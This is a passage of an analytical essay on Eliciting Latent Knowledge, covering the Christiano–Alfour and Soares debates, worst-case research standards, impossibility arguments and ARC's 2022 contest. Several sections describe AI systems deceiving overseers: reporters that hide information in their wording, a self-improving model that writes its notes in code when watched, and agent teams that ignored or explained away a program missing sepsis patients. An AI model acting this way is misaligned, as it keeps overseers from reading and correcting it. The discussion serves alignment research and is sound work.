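Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company, raised a different doubt in a written discussion with Christiano in December 2022. Christiano described a simple scheme in which one network has two outputs. One proposes plans, and the other answers people's questions about them, such as what will happen to a room's temperature if they turn on a machine. People use the answers to score the plans, and both outputs learn from the same data. ELK would keep the answers truthful.

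Alfour was willing to assume that this works at first, but he worried about what happens as the network takes notes, searches the internet, and uses tools and other models. More and more of the thinking would happen outside the network. Eventually the system that predicts, acts and learns would be much bigger than the network, and the network's own beliefs would no longer matter much. He compared this to how people's aims shifted as they acquired writing, states and markets. The network might not even notice that it had become part of a larger system.

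Christiano conceded that training on human ratings and reading a model's internals don't help with this risk. He also agreed that, in principle, a network with only pencil and paper could deliberately disempower everyone without representing that fact internally. Even a perfect reporter attached to that network would have no representation of that fact to translate.

But he thought the argument only defers the explanation. If an AI is hard to align because it will build or join a bigger system that is hard to align, someone still has to explain why the bigger system is hard to align. If the explanation is that it will build something bigger still, the argument never identifies an actual difficulty. People would also score the AI's plans partly by their effect on alignment, so a plan to hand control to an unreliable successor should get a low score.

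Christiano also imagined someone worrying, before the invention of writing, about how writing would change what people value. The sensible response would have been to leave later generations in a good position to deal with the problem, since they would have a long time to do so. AI speeds up both the problem and the work on it. Alfour would therefore have to show that AI systems will change quickly in ways they are trying to avoid, and that they won't get better at avoiding those changes just as quickly. He agreed that he had to show this, but the two ran out of time.

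This argument is a good answer to the claim that aligning the first AI is pointless. As a defense of ELK it is less convincing, because it relies on aligned AIs to notice the problem, and Christiano had conceded that the problem might not be visible from inside the network.

ARC had already considered a small version of this case. Besides the predictor that trains its own smaller model, Christiano and colleagues describe one that does part of its thinking in a "cognitive scratchspace", which could be literal pen and paper or an outside calculating device. An algorithm run there might need an inner reporter too. They expect a realistic AI to contain a fuzzy mess of such places, but see no particular reason to think this makes the problem impossible. Their approach does require someone to find the places where knowledge forms, which would be difficult if they were scattered across many tools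 and other people's models.

Recent experiments confirm part of Alfour's worry by showing that groups of language models can behave in ways their members' individual behavior would not suggest. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), agents played a game in which they had to agree on a word. The researchers recorded which word agents preferred before they interacted, then compared it with the word that won across 1,000 runs. Some groups settled on the word their members had initially disfavored.

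*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) describes populations in which every agent runs on the same model and supports one of two opinions. At each step, a randomly chosen agent receives the opinions of all the others and then states its own. Conformity to the majority could override the preference the group would otherwise have shown. The effect varied with the model, and for one pair of opinions it disappeared when the researchers switched to Llama 3.1 8B.

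In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a real hazard. They asked either one agent or a team of nine to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The team had a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings.

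With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 36 with Opus 4.7, but about 1 with Sonnet 4.6 and 5 with Opus 4.1. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, so the problem doesn't simply grow with capability.

Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the whole system was safe, and more likely to ignore a problem they found, explain it away or treat it as someone else's job. ELK would help with only some of this. A truthful reporter could reveal that an agent had seen the program miss patients and kept quiet. But if nobody has run the finished program on real data, there may be no agent who knows that it misses patients, in which case questioning all nine would not reveal the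 problem.

The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements for the whole system and give one programmer the authority to enforce them. This ordinary management practice brought the teams back to roughly the single agent's level of safety, which favors Christiano's view that people and AIs can deal with such problems as they arise. But Srinivasan and colleagues could read every transcript and score every program on a test set, whereas Alfour had in mind systems too large and complicated for anyone to check in this way.

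### Which senses of "central" survive

The matrix and the child AI count against the claim that ELK is sufficient, though mainly for systems whose planner the reporter can't read. Marks's doubt about step 1 also counts against it, because if the doubt is correct, developers would need some other method to turn ELK's narrow answers into a goal.

CoinRun is stronger evidence against the claim that solving ELK would be sufficient for safety, since the agent fails even though its reward is perfect. But it also gives some support to the claim that ELK is representative, because in both problems different models get the same training score, so the score can't determine which one training produces.

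If advanced AI resembles the alien that needs brain surgery, ELK may not be the bottleneck, because most of the work would remain after the AI had told people everything it knows. Alfour's growing system casts doubt on both the claim that solving ELK would be enough to make AI safe and the claim that ELK is the bottleneck. It may also weaken the claim that ELK is representative, because a method for extracting what a model knows might not help with facts that no single model knows.

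All of these examples concern what could still go wrong if overseers could get truthful answers, so they are not evidence against the claim that ELK is necessary.

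## Whether the hard part begins when capabilities jump

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) believes that research on ELK doesn't address the moment when alignment becomes hardest. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he predicts a "sharp left turn", when AI systems suddenly start to work well in domains far outside their training. Skill in some of these domains would let them reshape the world in ways that humans can but chimpanzees can't. He expects that their alignment won't generalize along with their capabilities.

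Soares argues that an AI can learn how to achieve things from almost any experience, but that few experiences teach it what to aim for. People who misunderstand physics find out when their bridges fall down, but no such failure corrects people who build good bridges for a bad purpose. He often compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favored people who had descendants, but people became clever enough to invent birth control.

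### Soares's argument

Soares applied this idea to ELK in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022). He wrote his objection as an imagined conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, another alignment researcher, because Christiano had been on vacation when Soares last tried to understand ELK. He warned readers that he was probably misunderstanding the proposals in important ways.

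The imaginary Greenblatt wants to train a reporter alongside an AI as it grows more capable. The reporter reveals when the AI starts to contemplate deception. A third system then exposes the bad behavior to gradient descent, which trains it away. Soares's objection has five premises:

1. At some point the AI's capabilities will suddenly generalize far beyond its training, and flaws in its alignment that made no difference before will start to matter.
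2. The new capabilities may not come from gradient descent, so developers may not be able to use gradient descent to correct the AI quickly.
3. The AI may begin to think in concepts that the reporter can't read.
4. A reporter that can still read them must be very capable itself, and may have to go through a sharp left turn of its own.
5. Nobody knows how to keep a system pursuing any chosen goal, including accurate reporting, through such a turn.

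He concludes that the plan assumes the hard part away.

To support the premise about gradient descent, Soares points out that humanity's sudden growth in technical knowledge accumulated in culture, not genes. To show how a reporter might fall behind, he imagines scientists who scan mammals' brains throughout their evolution and decode the visual cortex well enough to tell what an animal is picturing. Once the animals invent language and abstract concepts, these tools are of little use for following their thoughts about topology.

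The last premise matters most, because if it is true, even a reporter that kept up would fail. Soares compares honest reporting to the goal of turning as much of the universe as possible into diamond. He thinks nobody knows how to make a very capable AI stick to that goal, and he expects truthfulness to be harder. Diamond is a particular arrangement of carbon atoms, whereas truthfulness depends on what the listeners believe and on which translations of the AI's concepts would mislead them.

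Yet Soares also writes that an AI that predictably gave truthful answers after a sharp left turn would be an enormous advance, because its developers would have learned to keep a highly capable system directed at something they chose. A worst-case solution to ELK would have to keep working after the turn, so it would solve much of his problem, though he would still want the AI to accept correction. He also welcomes research on natural abstractions, the hypothesis that different minds arrive at largely the same concepts, because it might identify an AI's concepts in a way that survives changes in how the AI represents the world. Identifying concepts in this way is close to what ARC calls ontology identification. So his main objection is that work on ELK won't produce a lasting solution, and he has much less doubt that such a solution would be important.

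### Whether ELK was ever meant for this

One ARC researcher replied that the imaginary plan was not ARC's, because ARC does not rely on asking an AI whether it is being deceptive. He said the sharp left turn is roughly an inner alignment problem, while ELK is an ingredient of outer alignment.

He added that developers would be in trouble even if capabilities grew smoothly, because the tasks on which they can currently train a powerful AI reward it for things that imply disempowering people. Someone who knew how to cope with the turn would therefore still have a substantial part of alignment left to solve.

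This is a good reason to work on ELK, but it doesn't fully answer Soares, because the turn could also make the reporter fail on questions that people can't answer. Another reply from ARC's side made this point and suggested that the main disagreement with Soares probably arises within ELK itself.

### Four other sources of capability

In a long reply to Soares, Christiano agreed that an AI could gain capabilities in ways other than gradient descent, and said he often thought about four of them. He considered some of them real problems but none decisive.

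An AI might search internally for hypotheses that fit its data or for strategies that work. Christiano thinks aligning this inner search is much like aligning gradient descent, except that developers can't do it directly and would have to get gradient descent to produce a model that aligns its own search. Training must therefore reward the model for doing so, and an aligned search must be nearly as easy to learn as an unaligned one. He tentatively thought that ARC's approaches to ontology identification, if they worked at all, would provide that reward. He saw no reason in principle why the second requirement would be hard to meet, but found it difficult to say more without a complete alignment method.

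Something like natural selection might also happen inside the AI. Patterns of thought that gain influence would come to dominate its behavior, even though the AI never predicted that they would work well. This is harder to control than a deliberate search. In an extreme case, a large enough neural network might be catastrophically misaligned before any training, just because some patterns of activity outcompete others while it processes a single input. Christiano suggested that developers could run deliberate searches powerful enough to outperform the accidental selection. He called this tough but not obviously impossible, and gave it low priority because it was so remote from existing systems.

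The AI might instead reason about how to think better. Christiano hopes an aligned AI would try to do this in an aligned way. To adapt Soares's analogy, if people had cared about the amount of human DNA in the universe, they would have tried to develop a culture that increased it.

Finally, the AI might invent algorithms with alignment problems of their own, much as well-meaning people might build an AI whose goal is to make paperclips. Christiano takes this possibility seriously. He replies, as he later did to Alfour, that an aligned AI would also see the danger and work on it.

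In his answers about better thinking and new algorithms, Christiano assumes that the AI is aligned when the new capabilities arrive. Soares expects it to have flaws that neither the AI nor its developers have noticed, and such an AI might not try to preserve what its developers wanted. They therefore disagree about how well aligned the AI has to be before its capabilities jump, and Christiano's list doesn't resolve that disagreement.

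### One training step at a time

Christiano had a more direct answer to the worry that the reporter would fall behind. ARC wants to update the reporter whenever the model changes. Suppose that M_t is the model after t steps of training and R_t is an honest reporter for it. Gradient descent changes the model slightly:

M_{t+1} = M_t − η∇L(M_t)

Here ∇L(M_t) is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η is a small number that sets the step size. Developers then need a way to turn R_t into an honest reporter R_{t+1} for the new model. If they start with an honest R_0 and can do this at every step, the reporter will stay honest throughout training, however strange the model's concepts become.

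This weakens the comparison with brain scans, because the scientists in that story had stopped updating their tools. Christiano also rejected the idea that the reporter is a separate AI that has to decode an alien mind, since ARC's reporter is part of the model.

The argument has two gaps. First, nobody has shown how to carry out even one of these updates reliably. Christiano would accept that, since he thought that part of Soares's objection amounted to the claim that ELK might be unsolvable. Second, the argument covers only changes to the model's weights. An AI can also become more capable while its weights stay the same, and then there is no training step at which to update the reporter.

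Christiano asked Soares for a concrete description of what the AI computes after the turn and why that computation still tracks reality in unfamiliar situations, so that they could ask whether the reporter would track it too. ARC tests its own ideas against concrete cases, such as an AI with a causal model that holds everywhere, one that makes longer and longer chains of valid deductions, and one that keeps learning by trial and error after deployment.

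He anticipated the objection that any example a person can write down is too easy, because the real danger is AI reasoning that people can't understand. One way around this is to take a fact about reasoning that people discovered by luck and ask whether an alignment method would have worked if they had never discovered it. Researchers can also suppose that an AI's reasoning depends on some fact of physics or mathematics that no human knows. Some of ARC's proposals, such as favoring reporters that compute less, don't depend on whether people understand the AI's reasoning.

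Another commenter offered a case of the kind Christiano wanted. A language model with frozen weights has a goal, access to data and somewhere to store text. It writes down hypotheses, tests them and records the results, and it learns to write better prompts for itself. The whole system becomes more capable without any gradient descent and outpaces the reporter, whose weights are also frozen. The commenter compared the system to an immortal scientist with a poor memory, locked in a very difficult escape room. She keeps notes on the puzzles and how she solved them, and writes the notes in code if she thinks the room's designer reads them.

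This is the best support for Soares in the discussion, but it doesn't make ELK irrelevant. The frozen model still has to understand the notes when it uses them, so a reporter might translate what it understands. The reporter would have to keep doing this as the notes improved, even for thoughts unlike any in its training. ARC had already included a model that thinks on a scratchpad among the hard cases for ELK.

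### Whether a problem has to be concrete

John Wentworth, who works on natural abstractions, objected to Christiano's advice to find and work on the hardest difficulties that researchers can describe concretely. In a summary that he called uncharitable, Wentworth wrote that this advice assumes that finding a faithful concrete version of the problem "is not itself the hard part". If it is, Christiano's method will fail.

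Wentworth recommended looking at where many different strategies get stuck. When the obstacles seem similar, he thought researchers should try to state what they have in common. Even before they can state it exactly, they should mostly ignore strategies that don't address it. He compared Christiano to someone who claims to have no idea whether an updated Covid vaccine works until a large clinical trial ends. He also worried that Christiano's method would overlook dangers nobody had thought of.

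Christiano replied that by "concrete" he meant having examples that show why particular approaches fail, not being formal. Deceptive alignment passes this test, as do the mismatch between human and AI concepts and the ways debating AIs could exploit a human judge. He didn't think the sharp left turn passed, because existing strategies fail for more basic reasons. Nobody had a strategy that survived all the concrete objections but failed in a way that only a sharp left turn could explain.

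Christiano compared the dispute to one about cryptography. A cryptographer notices that an attacker can intercept messages between two people and impersonate each to the other, so she works on better ways to distribute keys. A skeptic tells her that the real difficulty is that security is hard, and that she is fiddling with known risks while ignoring unknown ones. Christiano thinks she is right to address the attack, and that people who are good at security spend most of their time on concrete risks.

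The comparison works against a skeptic who has nothing specific to offer. But a commenter suggested adding a third character, an engineer building a quantum computer. The cryptographer might defeat every attack she could describe and still lose to the engineer, because she was wrong about what attackers can do. The engineer's attack is concrete, and it seemed vague only to people who hadn't thought of it.

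Another participant pointed out that Wentworth's method could also lead researchers to spend any amount of time trying to formulate a problem that doesn't exist. Wentworth replied that they would probably notice, either because they found no pattern in the failures or because their attempts to formalize the problem broke down. That is plausible for a field with many failed strategies to compare. But according to Christiano, none of the failures so far looked like a sharp left turn, so Wentworth's method had little evidence to draw on for this question.

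Soares had included imaginary versions of Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah in the same post, and the real Ngo and Shah both replied. Ngo gave Soares's view a probability of roughly 20%. Shah thought the turn unlikely and preferred to work on the situations he did expect.

### What has happened since

AI systems have become far more capable since 2022, partly through training that resembles what worried Soares. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher quoted in Willison (2025), describes reinforcement learning on automatically checkable tasks, such as mathematics and code, as a major new stage of training. In this stage, models develop strategies that look like reasoning without anyone demonstrating them, such as breaking problems into intermediate steps and going back and forth until they find an answer.

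This is still gradient descent, so in principle developers could update a reporter at every step. The same is true of AlphaZero, a famous example of sudden progress that also learned by gradient descent. *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons for pessimism by MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, opens by recounting that AlphaZero surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. A jump can be alarmingly fast for the people watching and still consist of many small updates, which are what Christiano's argument depends on.

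Some evidence suggests that narrow training can produce broad capabilities. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) evaluated more than 20 reasoning models on science questions, coding, planning and other tasks. Most models that did well at mathematics did not transfer their gains to other domains. The researchers then trained versions of one model, Qwen3-14B, only on mathematics and found that broad generalization depended on the training method. The versions trained with reinforcement learning generalized well.

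It is less clear whether alignment generalizes too. The blogger Nayfeh describes research on fine-tuning models with worked examples of reasoning. Stronger models learned to reason better, while weaker ones only became more verbose, and the gains in reasoning came with a loss of safety. This result is much like the one Soares predicted, but the loss of safety was gradual and researchers could measure it, so developers can train against it.

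Other observers are more encouraged. *AI in 2025*, a review of that year's research, calls the correlation between bad traits in current models the year's great safety discovery, and good news on balance. Developers could then treat one bad trait as a sign to look for others. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher whose views Soares had also criticized in 2022, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that he was quite positive about the alignment of current models. He expected developers to succeed if they only had to train away bad behavior that was easy to detect, but he remained very worried that aligning future models would be harder.

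Models have stayed more readable in some respects than in others. They do long reasoning largely in written text, which people can read without a reporter. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in 2024, it said it would not train the hidden reasoning to comply with its policies or please users, because it wanted to monitor the model's real thoughts. Participants in a discussion of *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems* disagreed about whether the company had kept to this with a later model, o3. The written reasoning could become a kind of culture that overseers can follow, but only if developers don't train models to make it look good and the models don't learn to hide things in it.

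Neural networks were still mostly opaque in 2025. According to Astral Codex Ten, researchers had some early success matching groups of neurons to concepts, but this had given way to confusion by 2024–2025. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, pointed out that this opacity makes it hard to know how dangerous models are. At the time he knew of no solid evidence of deception or power-seeking outside artificial tests, but he thought this was partly because nobody could catch a model thinking deceitful thoughts. The lack of such evidence was therefore only weak evidence that models were honest.

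### Why good behavior now does not reassure Soares

None of this has changed Soares's mind. In 2025 he and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' summary, the book argues that people will lose control of superhuman AI by default. When the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked Soares why the helpfulness of models like ChatGPT and Claude shouldn't give people hope, he answered with the analogy to human evolution.

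The analogy to human evolution has a well-known weakness. A commenter on Soares's 2022 post argued that evolution shaped how people's brains learn and what they find rewarding, and that each person then acquired goals from experience, so evolution never trained those goals directly. The commenter thought the way people acquire values during their lives was a better guide to how an AI would acquire them. On that view, people's use of birth control is weak evidence about what happens when developers train an AI's behavior directly.

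Soares had already written in 2022 that he didn't expect much more advance evidence than people had then. This fits his prediction that alignment will fail after the turn and not before it. But a prediction of that kind also means that years of well-behaved models can hardly count against him. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu's critique of the book. A milder criticism, in Lawfare, is that the book leaves open how hard alignment is.

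Parts of the argument against ELK are easier to test than the prediction of catastrophe. Researchers could train a reporter on a model, let the model improve through notes and tools while its weights stay fixed, and see whether the reporter's answers get worse. If they did, that would be evidence for Soares's view well before any sharp left turn. Reliable answers would be only limited evidence for Christiano's view, because the improvement might be much smaller than the one Soares has in mind.

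Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, reviewed both sides in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025). He traced part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much AIs will learn on their own and how much people will supervise them. In a later comment, he agreed that there would be no sharp left turn if developers kept realigning the AIs, and if the AIs always thought much like their supervisors and were never more powerful than them. He considered that assumption dubious and was mostly pessimistic.

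It isn't obvious how much current models learn on their own in this sense. *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* argues that their abilities still come mainly from imitating human text. A commenter on that post noted that imitation can produce goals too. A model that has only learned to predict text may continue "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat, and once it has tools it can carry out such plans. But if most of a model's concepts come from human writing, they should be easier for a reporter to translate than those of the animal in Soares's story, which had invented its own language.

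## Whether a solution must work in the worst case

ARC would not accept a method that relied on AI systems thinking in concepts they learned from human writing, even if most systems end up doing so. In its builder-breaker game, one plausible counterexample defeats a proposal, even if the situation it describes is very unlikely.

A counterexample is plausible if it contains no contradiction and breaks no law of physics. Christiano and colleagues concede that no real AI will reason only by inference on a Bayes net. But an AI could reason about some things that way, so a method that fails on a Bayes net fails altogether.

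The limit on cost makes the standard much harder to meet. Suppose developers use AI assistants to speed up science until people understand everything the vault's AI understands, and so can correctly label even the subtlest thefts. ARC's counterexample is that gradient descent may be a cheaper way to acquire the same knowledge. A future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might cost much less to train than a system that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. In that case, the developers would run out of money while the AI still knew things they didn't.

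### A counterexample to gradual training

One proposal in ARC's 2022 contest resembles Christiano's later answer to Soares about updating the reporter step by step. Developers would train a series of predictors, each slightly more capable than the last, with a reporter for each. They would penalize how much each reporter differs from the previous one, rather than how complex it is. For the first, very simple predictor, direct translation may be the easiest way to answer questions. After that, a small update should be enough to keep the reporter honest, while turning it into a human simulator would require adding a whole model of human reasoning.

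The Alignment Research Center replied that a predictor may acquire a second, quite different way of predicting the world. Its example was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. Some patterns of cells, called gliders, travel across the grid. A predictor might start by tracking every cell and later learn to track gliders as objects.

Suppose the predictor begins to mix a small amount of the glider-based forecast into its output. It has barely changed, but an honest reporter now needs a second translator for the gliders. If that translator is more complex than a model of human reasoning, the penalty favors a human simulator for the new part. The reporter would then be honest about some facts and not others, depending on how the predictor stores them.

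This is a difficulty for Christiano's answer to Soares, because a small step for the predictor may require a large step for the reporter. ARC did not have to show that any predictor develops this way.

### Why ARC aims so high

ARC wants a solution that works in the worst case mainly because, if AI is improving quickly, researchers may not have time to replace a method that fails. A method that works for human-level AI may stop working soon afterwards, for example because it relied on AI being unable to outsmart people. There may be no clear warning before that happens.

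Christiano and colleagues also think their standard makes research faster, because they can test many methods on paper in the time it would take to implement one and run an experiment. They suspect a worst-case solution may even be easier to find than one that works in practice, because they can study very simple cases. A reporter that fails on a simple Bayes net would be unlikely to work on a messy, realistic AI, so the simple cases are a useful first test. And if a worst-case solution exists, requiring one leaves fewer methods to consider.

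ARC's other reason was that the models of 2021 were too weak to show the problem. That reason is somewhat weaker now, because models are far more capable and researchers can run experiments that were impossible then. But ARC had worried that there might be little time between when such experiments become easy and when developers need the answer. If ARC was right, the progress since 2021 makes methods worked out in advance more valuable.

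### Ranking methods by how much they lower the risk

One contest entrant, who later reviewed ARC's work on ELK, found the worst-case standard strange. He thought researchers should rank methods by how much they reduce the chance of catastrophe, rather than looking only for methods that would definitely work. He wanted to know whether ARC ever thought this way, for example by estimating that a method raises the chance of getting a direct translator by 2%.

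An example with invented numbers shows how the two standards differ. Suppose researchers can list the plausible ways an advanced AI might think and say how likely each one is. Method A produces an honest reporter in 80% of cases and fails in the 20% where the AI's concepts are alien to people. Method B works in 60% of cases, and its failures are unrelated to how alien the concepts are.

Both methods fail ARC's standard, though A works in more cases. But perhaps only some of these AIs could cause a catastrophe. Let d be the share of dangerous cases in which the AI's concepts are alien. A works in 1 − d of the dangerous cases and B still works in 0.6 of them, so A is better only if d is below 0.4.

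| Share of dangerous cases with alien concepts (d) | Dangerous cases in which A works | Dangerous cases in which B works |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 60% |
| 40% | 60% | 60% |
| 70% | 30% | 60% |
| 100% | 0% | 60% |

If all the alien AIs are dangerous and no others are, the chance of having a dangerous AI with a dishonest reporter is 20% under method A and 8% (0.2 × 0.4) under method B.

The entrant's standard can handle this, because he wanted to rank methods by risk rather than by how many cases they work in. But someone would have to estimate d. If ARC is right that a method may work on human-level AI and fail soon afterwards, d could be close to 1 for the methods that look best in experiments today.

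A high success rate can also mislead when the reporter fails on particular plans. Suppose a reporter is right about 99% of the vault's possible plans. The search procedure looks for the plan with the highest rating rather than choosing at random, and some of the highest-rated plans may be among the 1% the reporter gets wrong.

ARC's standard has a different weakness, which is that a developer can't use it to choose between A and B tomorrow. The entrant asked what ARC would do if it expected human-level AI within two years and still had no worst-case solution. Christiano and colleagues partly answer this by saying that their best guess at a practical method would use many of the ideas they had found counterexamples to. The counterexamples would also help the developer choose, because they would show that A's failures all involve alien concepts, which its 80% success rate doesn't show.

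### Whether ARC asks for too much

Another critic, replying to John Wentworth's account of what had gone wrong in alignment research, believed the field's biggest mistake was waiting too long to experiment on real machine-learning models. Worst-case ELK was one of his examples, because he thought it was framed without any attempt to connect the problem to an AI system that could plausibly exist.

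This criticism is partly fair, since ARC won't dismiss a case just because real systems are unlike it. But ARC's problem statement begins with a model trained by gradient descent, and it limits cost because developers would otherwise prefer a dishonest model. Someone who answered the critic drew too sharp a distinction between stopping a chatbot from insulting people and controlling an AI that can outsmart them. The CoinRun experiment, for instance, used a real model to test how a capable agent can end up with the wrong goal.

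A third complaint is that nobody could meet ARC's requirements. One reader asked whether a method really had to work for almost any model architecture and for a broad range of questions. If so, he thought the problem was fundamentally unsolvable and would not attempt it. The answer to both was "yes, approximately". A method that worked only for transformers, the architecture behind most language models, would still be interesting. Studying a single question, such as "Where is the diamond?", might also be a good way to do research, but the method should work for other questions too.

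The reader then asked about a method that works for any question but needs careful changes to the model's structure for each one. This would not meet ARC's requirements as they stand. It could still protect a vault whose owners have only a few questions, which suggests that some methods that fall well short of ARC's goal would still be useful.

### Translators of unlimited complexity

Some researchers have argued that no method could meet ARC's standard. One argument starts from how hard it is to compute an answer from what a model already represents. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, proposed a measure for this. An agent has L-knowledge of an answer if it can run a program that always gets the answer right and satisfies

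program length + log₂(running time) ≤ L

For example, a program 6 units long that runs for 8 units of time gives 9-knowledge, since 6 + log₂ 8 = 9. Demski argued that ELK is intractable if the direct translator can be arbitrarily complex.

A researcher whom Leo Gao had mentored explained why. Training can be thought of as starting with a probability for every possible reporter and then ruling out those that don't fit the data. The probabilities must add up to 1, so if there are infinitely many possible reporters, the very complex ones must on average start with very low probabilities. A sufficiently complex translator will therefore start with a much lower probability than a huge number of simpler reporters. People can label only a limited number of cases, and some of the simpler reporters, such as the human simulator, will fit all the labels.

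Gao reached a slightly more hopeful conclusion. He argued that in the worst case no method can find the direct translator unless it takes the predictor into account. Suppose two predictors both forecast a video of a safe diamond, but only one represents the theft. "The diamond is safe" is the honest answer for the predictor that doesn't represent the theft, but for the other it is the answer a human simulator would give. A method that chooses the same reporter for both will be wrong about one of them.

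A commenter objected that a reporter trained on one predictor would probably produce nonsense if someone attached it to another. That weakens the illustration, but Gao's conclusion still seems reasonable. It would rule out many proposals that only penalize some feature of the reporter, but not methods that depend on how the predictor works.

Christiano replied to Demski that the translator can be arbitrarily complex, but probably not relative to the predictor. The translator might always be 0.1% as complex as the predictor, for example, and so grow without limit as the predictor does. If a predictor "knows" only the facts it uses to lower its loss, then roughly

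complexity of translator ≤ complexity of predictor + a term for the human's model of the world

Training the two together might then not be much harder than training the predictor alone. Christiano added that arguments for impossibility very often depend on cases where it isn't clear whether the model knows the answer.

Gao's student was not convinced. He argued that even if a predictor represents where the diamond and the vault's walls are, someone still has to compute whether the diamond is inside. Such computations can be arbitrarily complex, and the number of possible questions is unlimited. He also thought Christiano's definition of knowledge was too narrow. Once the predictor expects a screen to cover the camera, nothing behind the screen affects its loss, so by that definition it knows nothing about what is there.

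He concluded that developers can put a limit on the complexity of answering any finite list of questions, and that such a list may be enough for a case like the vault. This limit makes an honest reporter possible but doesn't provide a way to find one. His argument for impossibility is fairly weak against narrow ELK, because checking whether a diamond lies within four walls takes very little computation.

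Gao also considered what developers could do if ELK turned out to be impossible in general. With luck, AIs might use concepts close enough to ours. Or it might be practical to speed up human science until it keeps pace with AI. In that case, ELK would only save effort, much as a reward model saves developers from having a person rate every output.

### A solution that seems too powerful

Another argument tries to show that a solution to ELK would have unbelievable consequences. Suppose people can answer a yes-or-no question correctly in an "easy set" of cases, E₀. A method for ontology identification then has to produce a reporter with two properties:

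- It never answers "yes" when the truth is "no".
- It answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

If the reporter says "yes" in a new case, that answer must be correct, so developers can add the case to the easy set. They can then train a new predictor and reporter on the larger set, E₁, and repeat:

E₀ ⊂ E₁ ⊂ E₂ ⊂ …

If they can always find a predictor whose computation is useful for the next step, the process can stop only when E contains every case. A small set of easy answers would then have produced an oracle that is always right, even about situations nobody has imagined.

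The researchers who made this argument found that hard to believe, because people extend their concepts to strange situations according to what they value. In their example, a surgical robot turns a dog into its own mirror image. The dog seems healthy, but it starves because its body can't digest any food on Earth, whereas turning a diamond into its mirror image does no harm. To know that "healthy" should not extend to the dog, a reporter would seemingly have to know what people want from dogs, yet its training data contained only factual answers. The researchers acknowledged that they had not proved ELK impossible.

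Several replies concern the repeated rounds, which could keep adding cases forever without covering all of them. For example, a classifier that can judge only short essays could learn in each round to handle one more blank space at the end of an essay, and never learn to judge a longer essay. The researchers agreed that they might need a stronger assumption, such as that each round solves some percentage of the remaining cases.

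Errors also build up. One commenter imagined a system with 20 switches, and so 2²⁰ possible states, half of them safe. If the reporter makes one mistake in 2¹⁰ answers and adds one state per round, it needs about 2¹⁹ rounds. The chance of getting them all right is

(1 − 2⁻¹⁰)^(2¹⁹) ≈ e⁻⁵¹²

which is less than 1 in 10²²². The researchers accepted that perfect accuracy was unreasonable. A reporter that is very reliable but not perfect would thus be useful to the vault's owners without leading to an oracle.

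Another reply is that a reporter can answer "ambiguous". The owners could then choose only plans for which the answer is clearly "yes", as ARC intends. The researchers answered that knowing when a case has become ambiguous also requires knowing what people value. The dog's owner could ask the factual question of whether the dog will be able to eat, but she has to think of it, which is the same difficulty as with Shimi's child AI.

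Neither argument shows that narrow ELK is impossible. The argument from repetition is most convincing against a method with a perfect guarantee for every case. ARC's narrow version requires less, because it covers only unambiguous questions whose answers are part of the model's latent knowledge.

### What the contest showed

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran its contest from January to February 2022 and offered prizes of up to $50,000. According to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, ARC evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round and awarded $70,000 to eight of them. By the end, it had received 197 proposals, of which 32 won prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 received honorable mentions of $1,000.

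A prize meant only that the Alignment Research Center had needed a new counterexample to the proposal. The center also considered how much that counterexample had to assume, so its prize decisions were less strict than its worst-case standard suggests.

The largest group of prizewinners wanted to reward a reporter for being useful to a second AI, such as one that uses the reporter's answers to guess what is going on inside the predictor. A human simulator's answers would seem to help little, because they depend only on the actions and the video. But a reporter could hide information in its choice of words. ARC thought this would nearly always be possible, so it gave only honorable mentions to proposals that failed for this reason.

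Better proposals restricted the possible answers and required them to be consistent. ARC then imagined a reporter that hides its code in answers about things nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Banning questions about the moon would not rule this out, because whenever tampering is possible, many facts can't be determined from the video, including whether anyone has tampered with the camera. The reporter could use its answers about those facts as part of the code. ARC thought this counterexample required a substantial extra assumption about the world, so these proposals won prizes.

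The contest supports ARC's claim that testing on paper is fast, because nobody could have run experiments on 197 methods in a couple of months. It doesn't show how many of the methods would fail on a real model. The lack of a solution also isn't strong evidence that none exists. ARC found that most entries explored approaches it had already considered and that they resembled one another more than it had expected, so they were far from 197 independent attempts. *Consider trying the ELK contest*, a post by Holden Karnofsky, who won a prize, says the contest was mostly meant to find people ARC might hire, rather than a solution. ARC then consisted of only Christiano and Xu.

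### ARC's forecasts and later work

In December 2021 Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance that ELK can be solved in the worst case, and a 25% chance that within a year ARC would make major progress that changed its whole picture of the problem. His co-authors had different views. ARC was optimistic that by the end of 2022 it would have made significant progress toward either a solution or a clear understanding of why the problem is hard.

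After the contest, an ARC researcher said that about nine months of work had mostly ruled out a simple trick. He had not seen anything like a fundamental obstacle, and he put the chance of solving the whole problem in the worst case at about one in three. ARC planned to continue until it found that its reasons for expecting a solution were wrong, or until it had worked for a long time without tangible progress.

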